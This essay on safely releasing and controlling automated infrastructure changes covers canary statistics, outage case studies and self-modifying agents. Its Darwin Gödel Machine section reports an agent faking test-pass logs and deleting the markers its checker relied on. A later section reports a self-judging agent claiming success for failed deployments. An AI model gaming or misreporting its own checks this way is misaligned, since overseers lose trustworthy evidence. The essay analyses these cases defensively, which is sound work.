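A canary release tests a change on real traffic. The shop might send 1 per cent of its requests to a new version of the checkout program and compare the error rate with that of an equal number of requests to the old one. Because errors are rare, even a bad version can look fine for a while by luck. The number of requests needed in each group is approximately:

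n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is the normal error rate and b is the higher rate the shop wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the formula gives roughly 23,500 requests. Out of 700 requests a second, a 1 per cent canary receives seven.

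| Error rate rises from 0.1% to | Requests in each group | Time with a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 56 minutes |
| 0.11% | 1.65 million | 2.7 days |

A canary that runs for ten minutes will therefore catch a disastrous version but will probably miss one that doubles the error rate. Raising the canary's share of traffic from 1 to 10 per cent cuts the time needed to detect a doubling from 56 minutes to under six, but exposes ten times as many customers. With a 1 per cent canary, a service with ten requests a second would take almost three days to detect a doubling, so small services need to give the canary a larger share.

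The standard settings are also fairly lenient. At 80 per cent power, the test misses one real doubling in five. At 5 per cent significance, a system that releases 20 harmless changes a day will stop about one of them by mistake. Checking the result every minute and stopping at the first significant difference produces many more false alarms, unless the test corrects for repeated checks. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so a single customer who sends thousands of faulty requests can distort the result.

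### Why a small canary cannot reveal an overload

Suppose the new checkout version makes two database queries per request instead of one, and the database can handle 1,000 queries a second. At 700 requests a second, the old version needs 700 queries a second. A canary that sends 1 per cent of requests to the new version raises this to 707, and every request succeeds. The database reaches its limit only when about 43 per cent of requests use the new version, and a full release would need 1,400 queries a second.

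Running the canary longer would not help. When the database overloads, requests from both versions fail, so the error rates of the two groups stay almost equal and the comparison does not reveal the problem.

Engineers can easily spot the extra work if they measure it directly. Even a tiny canary shows two queries per request, and multiplying that by full traffic gives 1,400. Canary comparisons should therefore include database queries, memory, connections and processor time per request, as well as errors. Releasing in steps and holding one of the later steps through a daily peak can reveal limits that nobody thought to measure. For example, GitHub's table migration of 4 May 2026 failed only near the weekly peak.

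### How Google's policy data bypassed the gradual release

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 shows how a fault in code can go undetected during a careful release until later data triggers it. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a Google customer's status page, reproduces Google's incident report. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Service Control runs separately in every region and reads its policies from a regional database, which receives updates from other regions almost instantly.

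On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the release because the faulty code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none arrived.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a person or an automated system (the report does not specify which) inserted a policy with unintended blank fields. Every region had a copy within seconds. Service Control had no error handling for the blank fields, so it repeatedly crashed, restarted and read the same policy worldwide.

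Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The code came with an emergency switch, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and had reached every region after 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In the larger ones, many copies of Service Control restarted at once and, because they did not wait a random time before retrying, overloaded the database they all depended on. This took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to resolve in Google's central US region. According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the knock-on effects lasted until after 6 p.m.

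A canary in a small region would not have revealed the restart overload either. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that such behaviour is generally hard to test because systems rarely run that way. Engineers can deliberately trigger it by restarting every copy in a large test region at once.

Google's report claims that a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on gradually, would have let Google catch the fault in staging. Surfing Complexity says it is unclear how a flag would have led Google to test for the fault there. A flag helps only if a policy with blank fields arrives while the code is still off in most places. If Google had finished turning the code on by 11 June, the same policy would have crashed every region the next day.

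Flags are configuration too, and they can fail like any other setting. Google Cloud (2025) reports that a configuration change on 19 May 2025 mistakenly disabled a flag, and customers had trouble with virtual machines for 8 hours and 42 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) reports that another configuration change, on 27 February 2026, opened a faulty path in the safety filter that all its Gemini models share. Errors lasted nearly two hours, and Google promised mandatory validation checkpoints for future rollouts.

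Google's promise to spread data gradually is more useful than the flag. If the policy had gone to one region first, Service Control would have crashed there within moments, and engineers could have stopped the update. A provider with 40 regions could update one, then two, four, eight, sixteen and the remaining nine, waiting 15 minutes between groups. The last group would start after 75 minutes. Until then, customers could have different quotas in different regions, which is a minor drawback for most changes.

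### How GitHub's repair caused the next day's failure

Repairs tend to get less testing than ordinary changes because people are in a hurry. After GitHub's expansion of 5 May 2026 hit an internal limit, engineers repairing it introduced configuration data in a form that the machine-allocation software could not handle. The first incident ended at 17:05 UTC, and the data caused no trouble until 06:45 the next morning, when daily traffic began to rise and the software could not allocate more machines. Engineers removed the data at 08:51, and the service recovered by 09:15.

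The second incident began nearly 14 hours after the first ended. Watching the error rate for an hour after the repair would probably have revealed no problem, because demand was falling and the existing machines could handle it. Requesting one new machine of each type straight after the repair would have been a better test. GitHub is making the software tolerate malformed data and adding an alarm for blocked allocations.

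The database migration that delayed GitHub's AI agents on 7 May was also recovery work, probably after the incident with the 32-bit numbers. Two of GitHub's nine incidents that month came from attempts to recover from earlier ones.

Data changes, repairs and any procedures that an agent writes for itself therefore need the same tests as code. For data, this means feeding blank, duplicated and oversized values to the program version now in production, then sending the real change to one region first. For a repair, it means trying the operations that the system will need at its next peak, such as starting new machines, and watching the system more closely until that peak has passed.

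Testing a repair prolongs the outage, but often by much less than a failed repair would. Suppose a trial in one region takes five minutes, and a bad repair causes a second outage that is as severe as the first and lasts two and a half hours, as GitHub's did on 6 May. Testing is then worth the delay if more than one trial in thirty prevents a bad repair.

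## Controlling changes to the system's own rules, memory and code

Unlike adding a server, saving a lesson from an incident or rewriting one of its own procedures changes the agent itself, so a slightly different system makes the next decision. Any tests the team ran before the change covered only the earlier version of the agent.

Mistakes also last longer when an agent can change its own rules. Suppose an agent handles 40 incidents a day, ten of which involve timeouts. Restarting the wrong program once disrupts one service, but if the agent saves the rule "restart the program whenever requests time out", it can repeat the mistake ten times a day until someone finds the rule. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the logs or tests that its operators use to judge it, which can make a harmful change look like an improvement.

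### Accepting a rewrite by proof or by score

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical program with an extremely strict rule for changing itself. It starts with a program that does its job, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its surroundings and its goal. The goal is a number called utility, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The search program produces possible rewrites and tries to prove this statement about each one:

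expected utility if the rewrite happens now > expected utility if the code stays as it is

The machine rewrites its code only when it has the proof. The rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the search program. If the machine keeps its current code, it could find a better rewrite later, so the proof also shows that waiting would not be better.

The drawback is that the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. To prove that a new scaling rule is better, an online shop would need axioms about how its customers behave and how its disks fail. If those axioms are wrong, the proof guarantees nothing about the real service. Proof is practical for narrower claims, such as those Anvil verifies about controllers.

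Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with test scores. Their system is a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and procedures, but not the language model underneath. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions. High scores and few offspring improve a version's chances, but every version has some chance.
2. Have the parent study the logs of its own test results, propose one new feature and write it into a copy of its code.
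3. Test the new version on a small set of programming tasks, and give promising versions more tasks.
4. Add the new version to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The models are old now, but the improvement seems real. The version that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, although no Polyglot task had influenced its selection.

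Picking the version with the highest score exaggerates the gain, however, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. The best version scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, but nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark. If 80 equally good versions each had a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the luckiest would typically score about 55 per cent. Operators should therefore retest the chosen version on tasks that were not used to choose it.

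The archive also makes this method unsuitable for a live service. Twice on the way to the best SWE-bench version, a new version scored lower than its parent. A lower score is harmless in an isolated test environment, but in production the weaker versions would be repairing customers' services.

More recent systems can change more of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the rules for managing its archive and choosing parents. Hyperagents makes the modification procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive a whole family of versions is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Changing tools during a task leaves little opportunity to test the changes before the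 agent uses them.

### How an agent disabled its own test

Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the company's account of a system it helped develop, describes an agent that produced a log showing that every test had passed, though it had never run the tests. The log became part of the model's input, so the agent then treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues then used the system to try to stop such fabrications. Whenever a tool really ran, the agent's code added markers to the record. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. A scoring program looked for them and gave each version up to 2.0 points.

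One version scored 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting invented results from its output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite an instruction not to change the markers, so the scoring program detected no problems. A rule that accepted the highest score would have selected this second version.

The developers noticed because the archive records every change to the code. They had hidden the scoring functions from the agent, having found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agent could see them. But hiding the functions could not prevent this case, because the agent could still change the evidence the functions relied on. These are individual cases rather than a measured rate, but they are enough to rule out letting an agent produce the only record of its own tests.

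### Scheduling rules that engineers can read

Google's data centres use rules written by a language-model system, with much tighter limits. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic evaluators score each version. The models then base new proposals on the most promising versions. One result is a scheduling rule for Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines.

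The rule reduces what VentureBeat calls "stranded resources". Suppose a machine has 32 processor cores, and its jobs fill all its memory but use only 20 cores. The other 12 cores are stranded because there is no memory left for another job. A better rule would place jobs that need a lot of memory alongside jobs that need mostly processor time.

Google DeepMind says that by May 2025 the rule had been in production for over a year, and that it recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be equivalent to 7,000 machines.

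Google DeepMind also stresses that the rule is readable code, which makes it easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. If Borg puts a job on an unsuitable machine, an engineer can work through the rule by hand to find out why, which would not be possible with a neural network's millions of internal numbers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) calls the search process autonomous, but the rule it produced here is ordinary code that engineers can review and test. The rule apparently stays the same until someone replaces it.

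Some changes can be tested more strictly than with a score. When AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, the new design had to pass verification that it still worked correctly. If a change is meant only to make something run faster or use fewer resources, checking that the results stay the same comes closer to Schmidhuber's standard without requiring axioms about the outside world.

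Beyer (2026) announced in July that AlphaEvolve was available to all Google Cloud customers, who supply an existing algorithm and their goals. Those goals determine which rules survive the search. If a customer scored scheduling rules only by how full they kept its machines, the search would favour rules that use up spare capacity. The evaluator should reject any such rule, however well it scores otherwise.

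### Turning incidents into playbooks

*A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that changes its own procedures while it runs applications on Kubernetes. After repairing a fault, the agent saves a playbook that explains how to recognise and repair that fault. It usually also saves a detector, a short program that looks for the symptoms.

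Suppose the checkout program refers to a settings file that does not exist. The first time, the agent investigates from scratch. It then writes a detector that finds any program with a missing settings file and points to the right playbook. When the fault recurs, the detector fires, and the agent confirms that the file is missing before following the playbook. Detectors are ordinary code, so the language model runs only when one fires.

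Li and colleagues let the agent learn from 50 incidents, froze its memory and gave it 30 new incidents with the same kinds of fault. The median repair took 282 seconds, compared with 584 for the same agent without memory. According to the paper's abstract, this result covers 11 applications, but the incident tests used four. Only a test of deploying applications from source code used all 11.

Memory made repairs faster but hardly more successful. The agent fully solved 18 of the 30 incidents with memory and 19 without it. In a separate series of 200 incidents, the success rates were 65.4 per cent with memory and 62.7 per cent without.

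Badly organised memory reduced performance. An agent that searched summaries and full records of past incidents solved 31.8 per cent of the 200 incidents, about half as many as the agent with no memory. It tended to settle on an early match and pursue the same cause even when later evidence pointed to a different one. The Self-Defining Operator coped better with misleading suggestions. In 9 of 30 incidents with unfamiliar faults, its detectors suggested irrelevant playbooks, but the agent checked and rejected them. Its success rate was the same as without memory.

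The deployment test provides good evidence for separating the evaluator from the system it evaluates. When a single agent both deployed an application and judged the result, it declared success every time, but only 4 of the 11 applications worked under simulated customer traffic. When a separate agent judged the result against a person's definition of health, all 11 worked. With the separate judge, the average deployment used about three and a half times as much model input and output and took 107 minutes instead of 46, partly because the single agent had stopped before it finished.

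The agent also cannot modify the interface it writes detectors against, and it stores every version of its memory in Git. The software rejects any detector that does not compile or names a nonexistent playbook. These checks catch malformed entries, but they would not catch a well-formed playbook with the wrong advice.

### Drift after ordinary learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how agents' safety changed as they learned from their work. They divide an agent into its model, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows. After each task, an update rule f changes one or more of these parts:

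new parts = f(old parts, what the agent did, feedback)

Designers choose f to improve performance on the agent's tasks, so it does not protect behaviour those tasks don't measure, such as refusing a harmful request. The table shows how far such behaviour deteriorated. The last column shows the results when the researchers added a written warning, for example that memories are for reference only.

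| What changed | Measurement | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of programming work | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory of programming work | Harmful coding requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory of customer feedback | Responses that harmed the user or the business | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow tuned for programming | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

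The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best, but it favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Reusing tools also created risks. In tests of eight models, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and then met a similar but riskier one, and 65.5 per cent of these trials were unsafe. For instance, a tool for unpacking archives might work well until an archive contains a file path designed to reach protected system files.

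These percentages do not predict how often an operations agent will go wrong. The customer-feedback figures come from 40 cases whose histories the researchers wrote to include bad shortcuts that had earned good feedback. Refusing harmful code is a different skill from repairing a database, and newer models may resist better. The results for warnings are more useful to an operator, because warnings helped in every case but never restored the original behaviour.

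Drift can be gradual or sudden. When models trained themselves for 200 steps, their safety declined gradually. A customer-service agent with a growing memory, by contrast, stayed stable for 50 conversations. Then it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. By the 60th conversation its safety had collapsed, and a trend line over the first 50 would not have shown this coming.

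### How one wrong playbook entry takes hold

An operations agent can learn to restart programs in much the same way. Suppose the shop's sales report locks a database table for ten minutes several times a week. Checkout requests time out while the table is locked, but the lock always clears by itself.

1. The agent stores the entry. It restarts the checkout program eight minutes after the timeouts begin, and two minutes later the lock clears. The agent saves "Checkout timeouts: restart the program", with one success out of one.
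2. The agent retrieves the entry. Two days later the symptoms return, and this playbook is the closest match. The agent restarts the program and the lock clears on schedule. The record is now two out of two.
3. Each use reinforces the entry. After 20 incidents it has a perfect record and ranks above every alternative. The agent has never tried stopping the report, which would end each incident in about a minute, so the better repair has no record at all.
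4. The agent applies the entry where it does damage. On the busiest day of the year, checkout times out because the database is close to its limit. The agent restarts every copy of the program at once, and the copies overload the database as they all reconnect.

Every measurement in this example is correct, since the service did recover after each restart, but the agent has no record of what would have happened without a restart. The Self-Defining Operator could make the same mistake, because its repair session ends when the detectors report that the application is healthy. Its rule of confirming the cause first would help only if the playbook named the right cause.

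The timing reveals the error. If restarts worked, recovery would follow soon after each one, whenever the agent made it. Here, recovery always comes ten minutes after the timeouts begin. Operators can also test the restarts by having separate software skip them at random in a quarter of mild incidents. Over 20 mild incidents, the software would skip about five restarts, and those incidents would recover just as quickly.

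### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

The system should be able to propose a new version of itself but not decide whether the version is good enough. In practice, its credentials must not allow it to change:

- the test cases or their expected results
- the program that runs and scores the tests
- the logs and measurements that the scoring program reads
- the pass mark, or the setting that puts a new version into service

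Logs are the easiest part to overlook. If the surrounding platform had recorded each tool call in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the agent could not have hidden its fabrications by deleting markers from its own code. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

Assigning the two jobs to separate agents is not enough if both can write to the same files. An operator who adopts a design like the Self-Defining Operator should give the repairing agent read-only access to the health checks. The evaluator also needs evidence that does not depend on a language model's output, because two copies of one model may miss the same faults. The shop could place a test order every minute and check that the payment and stock records both change.

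A protected evaluator can become outdated. If the shop adds a new payment method and nobody adds a test order for it, the agent can break that payment method and still pass the tests. Someone outside the agent's control therefore has to update the tests as the service changes.

### Giving memories a version and an expiry date

Each saved entry should record which incident it came from, what evidence supported it and which version of the agent wrote it. The log of each repair should name the entries the agent used. With these records, engineers who discover that the restart playbook is wrong can find the 20 incidents it influenced and any later playbooks the agent based on those incidents. Deleting only the original entry would leave those later playbooks in place.

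An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed error can last, but Li and colleagues argue against removing entries merely because the agent rarely uses them. A playbook for a fault that occurs once a year may be the hardest for the agent to work out again, and a 90-day limit would delete it long before the fault recurred.

A compromise is to keep the entry after 90 days but restrict its use. The agent could still read the playbook as a suggestion, but could not act on it unattended until it passed a new test. Changes to the application should trigger the same review. The Self-Defining Operator already marks a playbook for review when a code change removes or renames something it refers to.

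### Fixed tests and frozen periods

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. A useful set of these tests for an operations agent would replay past incidents in a test cluster, including some where the right action is to wait or ask a person. The set should also cover behaviour the agent is not trying to improve. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, tests that measured only programming skill would have missed the fall in refusals.

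The test set has to be fairly large to catch small declines. Suppose a new memory makes the agent fail 5 per cent of the cases it used to handle correctly. A set of 20 independent tests would miss the problem 36 per cent of the time, and a set of 60 would miss it about 5 per cent. Operators should keep some tests hidden from the agent, because it could otherwise learn the answers to those incidents.

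Running these tests after every incident would use a lot of resources, so freezing the agent's rules, memory and code between scheduled releases is easier. During a frozen week, the agent can queue new playbooks but cannot use them. At the end of the week, the evaluator tests the whole batch together, since two entries that are harmless alone may conflict. A batch that passes can start with a canary release and then stay fixed for another week. Freezing also ensures that the team's reliability measurements during that period all describe the same agent.

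The drawback is slower learning. In Li and colleagues' test, memory saved about five minutes on a typical recurring fault, so a fault that returned three times before the next release would add about 15 minutes of repair time. But if the agent could use new entries immediately, a wrong rule about timeouts that applied ten times a day would affect 70 incidents in a week.

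## Limiting, stopping and undoing changes

Some bad changes will pass every test. The damage they do then depends on how far they spread before someone stops them and whether anyone can undo them.

### Speed limits and floors

A velocity limit caps how much capacity or configuration an automated system may change in a given time. Suppose an online shop has 1,000 servers and needs 700 to handle its current load. A faulty controller starts removing healthy servers, and engineers take ten minutes to notice. The table compares limits of 2 per cent and 20 per cent of the original servers per minute.

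| Minutes since the fault began | Servers left, 2% limit | Servers left, 20% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 | 800 |
| 2 | 960 | 600 |
| 5 | 900 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | 0 |

With the lower limit, customers notice nothing and engineers have 200 servers to replace. With the higher limit, the shop is short of servers within two minutes and has none after five. If the software calculated each percentage from the servers still running, 817 servers would remain after ten minutes with the lower limit and 107 with the higher, so the higher limit would still cause an outage.

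A team can work out its own limit from its spare capacity:

highest safe rate = spare capacity ÷ (time to notice + time to stop)

The shop can spare 30 per cent of its servers. If engineers need ten minutes to notice the fault and five more to stop the controller, the limit on removals is 2 per cent a minute. This limit also slows legitimate changes. Halving the number of servers after a sale would take 25 minutes instead of two and a half. Additions should have a separate, higher limit.

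A velocity limit only postpones the outage if nobody notices the fault. A capacity floor, a minimum number of servers that the software cannot go below, works however long detection takes. But a floor of 300 servers might be enough at night and far too low during a sale, so it is better to calculate the floor from current load plus a reserve. A fixed minimum is still useful in case the load reading is wrong, as Slack's was in 2021.

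A cap on simultaneous changes limits how many can be unfinished at once. If the shop allows 50 servers to be out of service, the controller can't remove a fifty-first until a replacement passes its health check. If replacements fail to start, removals stop at 50, whereas a velocity limit would let them continue.

Controllers have to share these limits, because five controllers that may each remove 2 per cent a minute can together remove 10 per cent. The platform that carries out the removals should keep one count for all of them. Capping the number of configuration changes in progress at once also makes faults easier to trace. If ten changes are in progress when errors rise, engineers have ten possible causes to investigate.

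### How one command stopped Amazon S3

On 28 February 2017, an engineer working on S3, Amazon's storage service, ran a command from an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem that the billing process used. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, one input was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended. Some supported the index, which records where every stored object is, and others supported the subsystem that finds space for new objects. Both subsystems lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

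The command ran at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time. Customers in the Northern Virginia region could not read stored files until the index began answering requests at 12:26 p.m., and S3 was not back to normal until 1:54 p.m. The restart took up most of those four hours and 17 minutes. AWS had not fully restarted either subsystem in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown enormously since.

AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The engineer's mistake had affected two subsystems that the command was not meant to touch, and a single minimum for all of S3 might have allowed the same removal.

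AWS expected these changes to prevent another wrong input from causing a similar event. That is reasonable for this tool, but a different tool without the limits could still cause one, and AWS said it was auditing the others. AWS also brought forward work to divide the index into smaller parts, called cells, that engineers can restart and test separately, which shortens a full restart if one happens despite the limits.

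### What a stop control needs

Engineers also need a way to stop automation that is doing harm within its limits. A stop control should meet four conditions:

- It covers every controller that can change the system, including clean-up jobs and scheduled scripts.
- It stays on when a controller restarts or another program reapplies its settings.
- It leaves the last good state running, so that customers still get answers while nothing changes.
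- It works when the system it controls has failed.

Engineers who switch off controllers one by one rarely stop them all, because someone has to remember the complete list during an emergency. Withdrawing permission to make changes is more reliable because it also stops controllers that nobody listed. The programs that serve customers need separate credentials, or this would disable them too. Engineers also have to cancel queued requests, because if a controller has requested 500 deletions, another program can still carry them out after the controller stops.

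When AWS disabled its DNS automation worldwide after the outage of October 2025, existing records could keep directing traffic. If the shop freezes its automation in the same way, it has no autoscaler, so engineers need to have spare capacity running when the freeze begins or add servers by hand.

### The autoscaler that came back on

Before Reddit's outage on 11 August 2016, its engineers had turned off the autoscaler by changing a setting by hand. They did this because they were moving ZooKeeper, the software that stored the server health information the autoscaler relied on, to new infrastructure.

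According to BYU-SE's *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, which summarises and quotes Reddit's account, a package manager (a program that keeps software and its settings in a prescribed state) then detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler restarted, read the partly moved data and, in Reddit's words, "terminated many of our application servers", along with caching servers, in 16 seconds. The Register (2016) reported that the package manager had switched ZooKeeper back on, but in the account BYU-SE quotes, it was the autoscaler.

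The site was down for about 90 minutes. According to Educative's *Outage Amplification*, it then ran slowly for about another 90 because the replacement caches started empty.

The package manager was working as intended when it undid a change that nobody had recorded in the approved configuration. Reddit's engineers could have made "autoscaler off" the approved setting, and the package manager would then have kept the autoscaler off instead of restarting it. Removing the autoscaler's permission to terminate servers would have been safer still, unless the package manager also managed that permission. No engineer could have intervened within 16 seconds, but a cap of 50 servers out of service would also have limited the damage.

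A team can test for this problem in a few minutes. It turns on the stop, restarts every controller and runs the configuration software. Then it checks the platform's log for any change made after the stop.

### When the outage takes the repair tools with it

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook (2021) explains that the command was meant to assess how much capacity was available on its backbone, the network that links the data centres, but instead took down every connection. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands, but a bug prevented it from stopping this one.

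An automatic safeguard then took Facebook off the internet. Its DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that tell other networks how to route traffic to the DNS servers. Communications of the ACM quotes Facebook's explanation that the servers "became unreachable even though they were still operational." When one site loses contact with the data centres, withdrawing its routes sends users to a healthy site, but here every site had lost contact. A rule that the last few sites must stay online would have kept Facebook's domain names working, although its data centres would still have been cut off.

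According to BTW Media's summary of Facebook's account, engineers had lost both normal access to the network and out-of-band access, a supposedly separate route for reaching equipment when the main network is down. So they had to recover the system on site. The outage lasted about six hours.

AWS had a milder version of this problem during an S3 outage in 2017. The console for updating its public status page depended on S3, so for two hours AWS could not mark individual services as failing and had to use Twitter and a banner. GitHub's *January 28th Incident Report* (2016) states the general rule that a system needed for recovery "must be as reliable as the system being recovered."

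Buying a second tool does not make the stop control independent if both tools need the same login service. Engineers should trace what each step requires, including the network, name lookup, the login, the list of machines and the chat channel where people agree to act. They can then run a drill in which they block the production network and try to stop a controller.

Another option is to give controllers permissions that expire after ten minutes unless a separate system renews them. Engineers can then stop a runaway controller they can't reach by not renewing its permission, and the permission also lapses if the network splits. But a fault in the renewal system freezes every controller, including the ones that handle failover, so a service that uses this method must be able to run unchanged for several hours.

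### Undo and retry in STRATUS

Stopping a system prevents further damage, but changes already made still need to be reversed. STRATUS, a repair system that Chen, Pan and colleagues presented in 2025, builds a way to undo changes into every repair. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, but neither can change anything. A mitigation agent carries out repairs, and an undo agent reverses them. Ordinary software with a fixed set of states and permitted transitions determines which agent acts next.

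The system follows a rule called transactional no-regression. A transaction here is a short series of commands that the system either keeps as a whole or reverses as a whole. STRATUS measures how unhealthy the system is before and after each one, and keeps the changes only if:

severity after the transaction ≤ severity before it

Suppose 5 per cent of the online shop's checkout requests are failing. The mitigation agent changes a connection setting and restarts the program, and failures rise to 12 per cent. The undo agent restores the old setting, which returns failures to 5 per cent. The mitigation agent then tries a different repair, taking the first one's result into account.

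Without the undo, the second attempt would start from 12 per cent, with the symptoms of two faults mixed together. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success from the original state. At least one of three independent attempts would then succeed about 66 per cent of the time. If each failed attempt left changes behind that halved the next one's chance, that figure would fall to about 45 per cent.

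The guarantee depends on three assumptions, and each can fail in production.

- **Only one writer changes the system at a time.** STRATUS gives its agents a lock for this, but a lock binds only the programs that use it. If an autoscaler raises the shop from ten copies to fifteen during a repair, restoring the earlier record would cut it back to ten.
- **Undo really restores the earlier state.** A setting is easy to put back. A restarted program has lost whatever it held in memory, and Reddit's caches took about 90 minutes to refill.
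- **Each transaction contains a limited number of commands.** This limits how long the system can go without a check, but not how much harm one command can do in that time. A repair that blocks every order for three minutes and then reverses itself satisfies the rule.

The rule also depends on how severity is measured. Deleting an unused backup leaves every request working, so STRATUS could treat the deletion as harmless and keep it. Engineers would need to include backups and spare capacity in the measurement, along with errors and response times.

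STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as competing agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, with several language models. Chen and colleagues report that the no-regression rule itself improved repairs. But in the later AOI comparison, STRATUS failed most of its attempts with a small open model, so an undo mechanism does not make up for a weak diagnosis.

Neither benchmark is a live service with customers, which is typical of the field. Balasubramanian could determine the kind of evidence used in 1,003 studies. Of these, 66.2 per cent used prototypes or testbeds and 15.8 per cent used production data or deployments.

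Checking a repair before it runs avoids some of the need for undo. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes agents that can express only seven kinds of action. A small trusted program validates each proposal's scope, type and possible conflicts. If it rejects one, it reports the broken constraint to the planning agent, which gets up to three attempts. A separate agent then reviews the accepted plan. Rejected proposals never run, so they leave nothing to reverse. But validation can approve a useless repair, and detecting that would still require STRATUS's before-and-after comparison. With only seven kinds of action, engineers could also work out in advance how to undo each one.

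### Actions that no rollback can reverse

Rollback restores the state of machines. It cannot recall something that has left the system or recreate information that no longer exists.

| Action | What remains after a rollback | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data with no copy elsewhere | The data is gone | Delay deletions and keep separate backups, which would have shortened PocketOS's interruption |
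| Sending a message | People or programs may have acted on it | Hold messages briefly, then send a correction if one was wrong |
| Making a payment | The money has moved, and a refund may arrive too late to prevent an overdraft | Check the payment's status before retrying, and refund duplicates |
| Publishing a password or key | Someone may have copied it | Replace it and look for signs of use |

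A refund is a new transaction that compensates for the original payment, and it can fail too. Engineers should therefore put irreversible steps last. To move a database, for example, they can copy the data, switch programs to the new copy and watch it through a busy week before deleting the original. Until then, they can switch back, as long as they also copy new data to the old database.

### A change too old to roll back

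Most release tools are built on the assumption that the harmful change is recent, but Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 came from a change it had begun releasing in July. Microsoft described the outage as "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outlook Down Still?*.

The July change altered the gateway servers that pass connections to Microsoft 365 services such as Exchange Online, which handles email. Under heavy load, parts of an internal process competed for the same resource until the server stopped responding. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, wrote in a post reproduced in Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026) that the problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had focused mostly on less powerful ones. The change was rolled out in stages and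 caused no trouble for more than three months.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes three conditions that then coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity (by nearly 14 per cent, according to Lamanna), Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North America reached its daily peak. As servers failed, automation redirected their traffic to others, which failed in turn. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the North American servers were unresponsive, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*.

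A limit on automated traffic moves might have prevented this. A routing problem in the eastern United States had made Microsoft's systems move all Teams traffic worldwide, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d'Outlook*. Microsoft plans to limit such moves to the affected region by the end of 2026 and reserve groups of gateway servers for each service in early 2027.

Lamanna wrote that the usual rollback and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change from several months earlier. Engineers had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* lists the five steps each server then needed: take it out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to service. The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. The update was working on part of the capacity by 07:20 the next morning,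 and IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* gives 16:10 as the end of the active impact.

Keeping every old version ready to run would be expensive, and later changes may depend on the new version. Operators can keep old versions only for components that every service shares, such as gateways. They would keep a switch that restores the old behaviour and test it on a few servers after each major release, including at peak load.

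### Letting traffic back in

At Microsoft, repaired servers failed again because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they returned to service. The company's automated recovery was not designed for a failure that affected so many servers at once.

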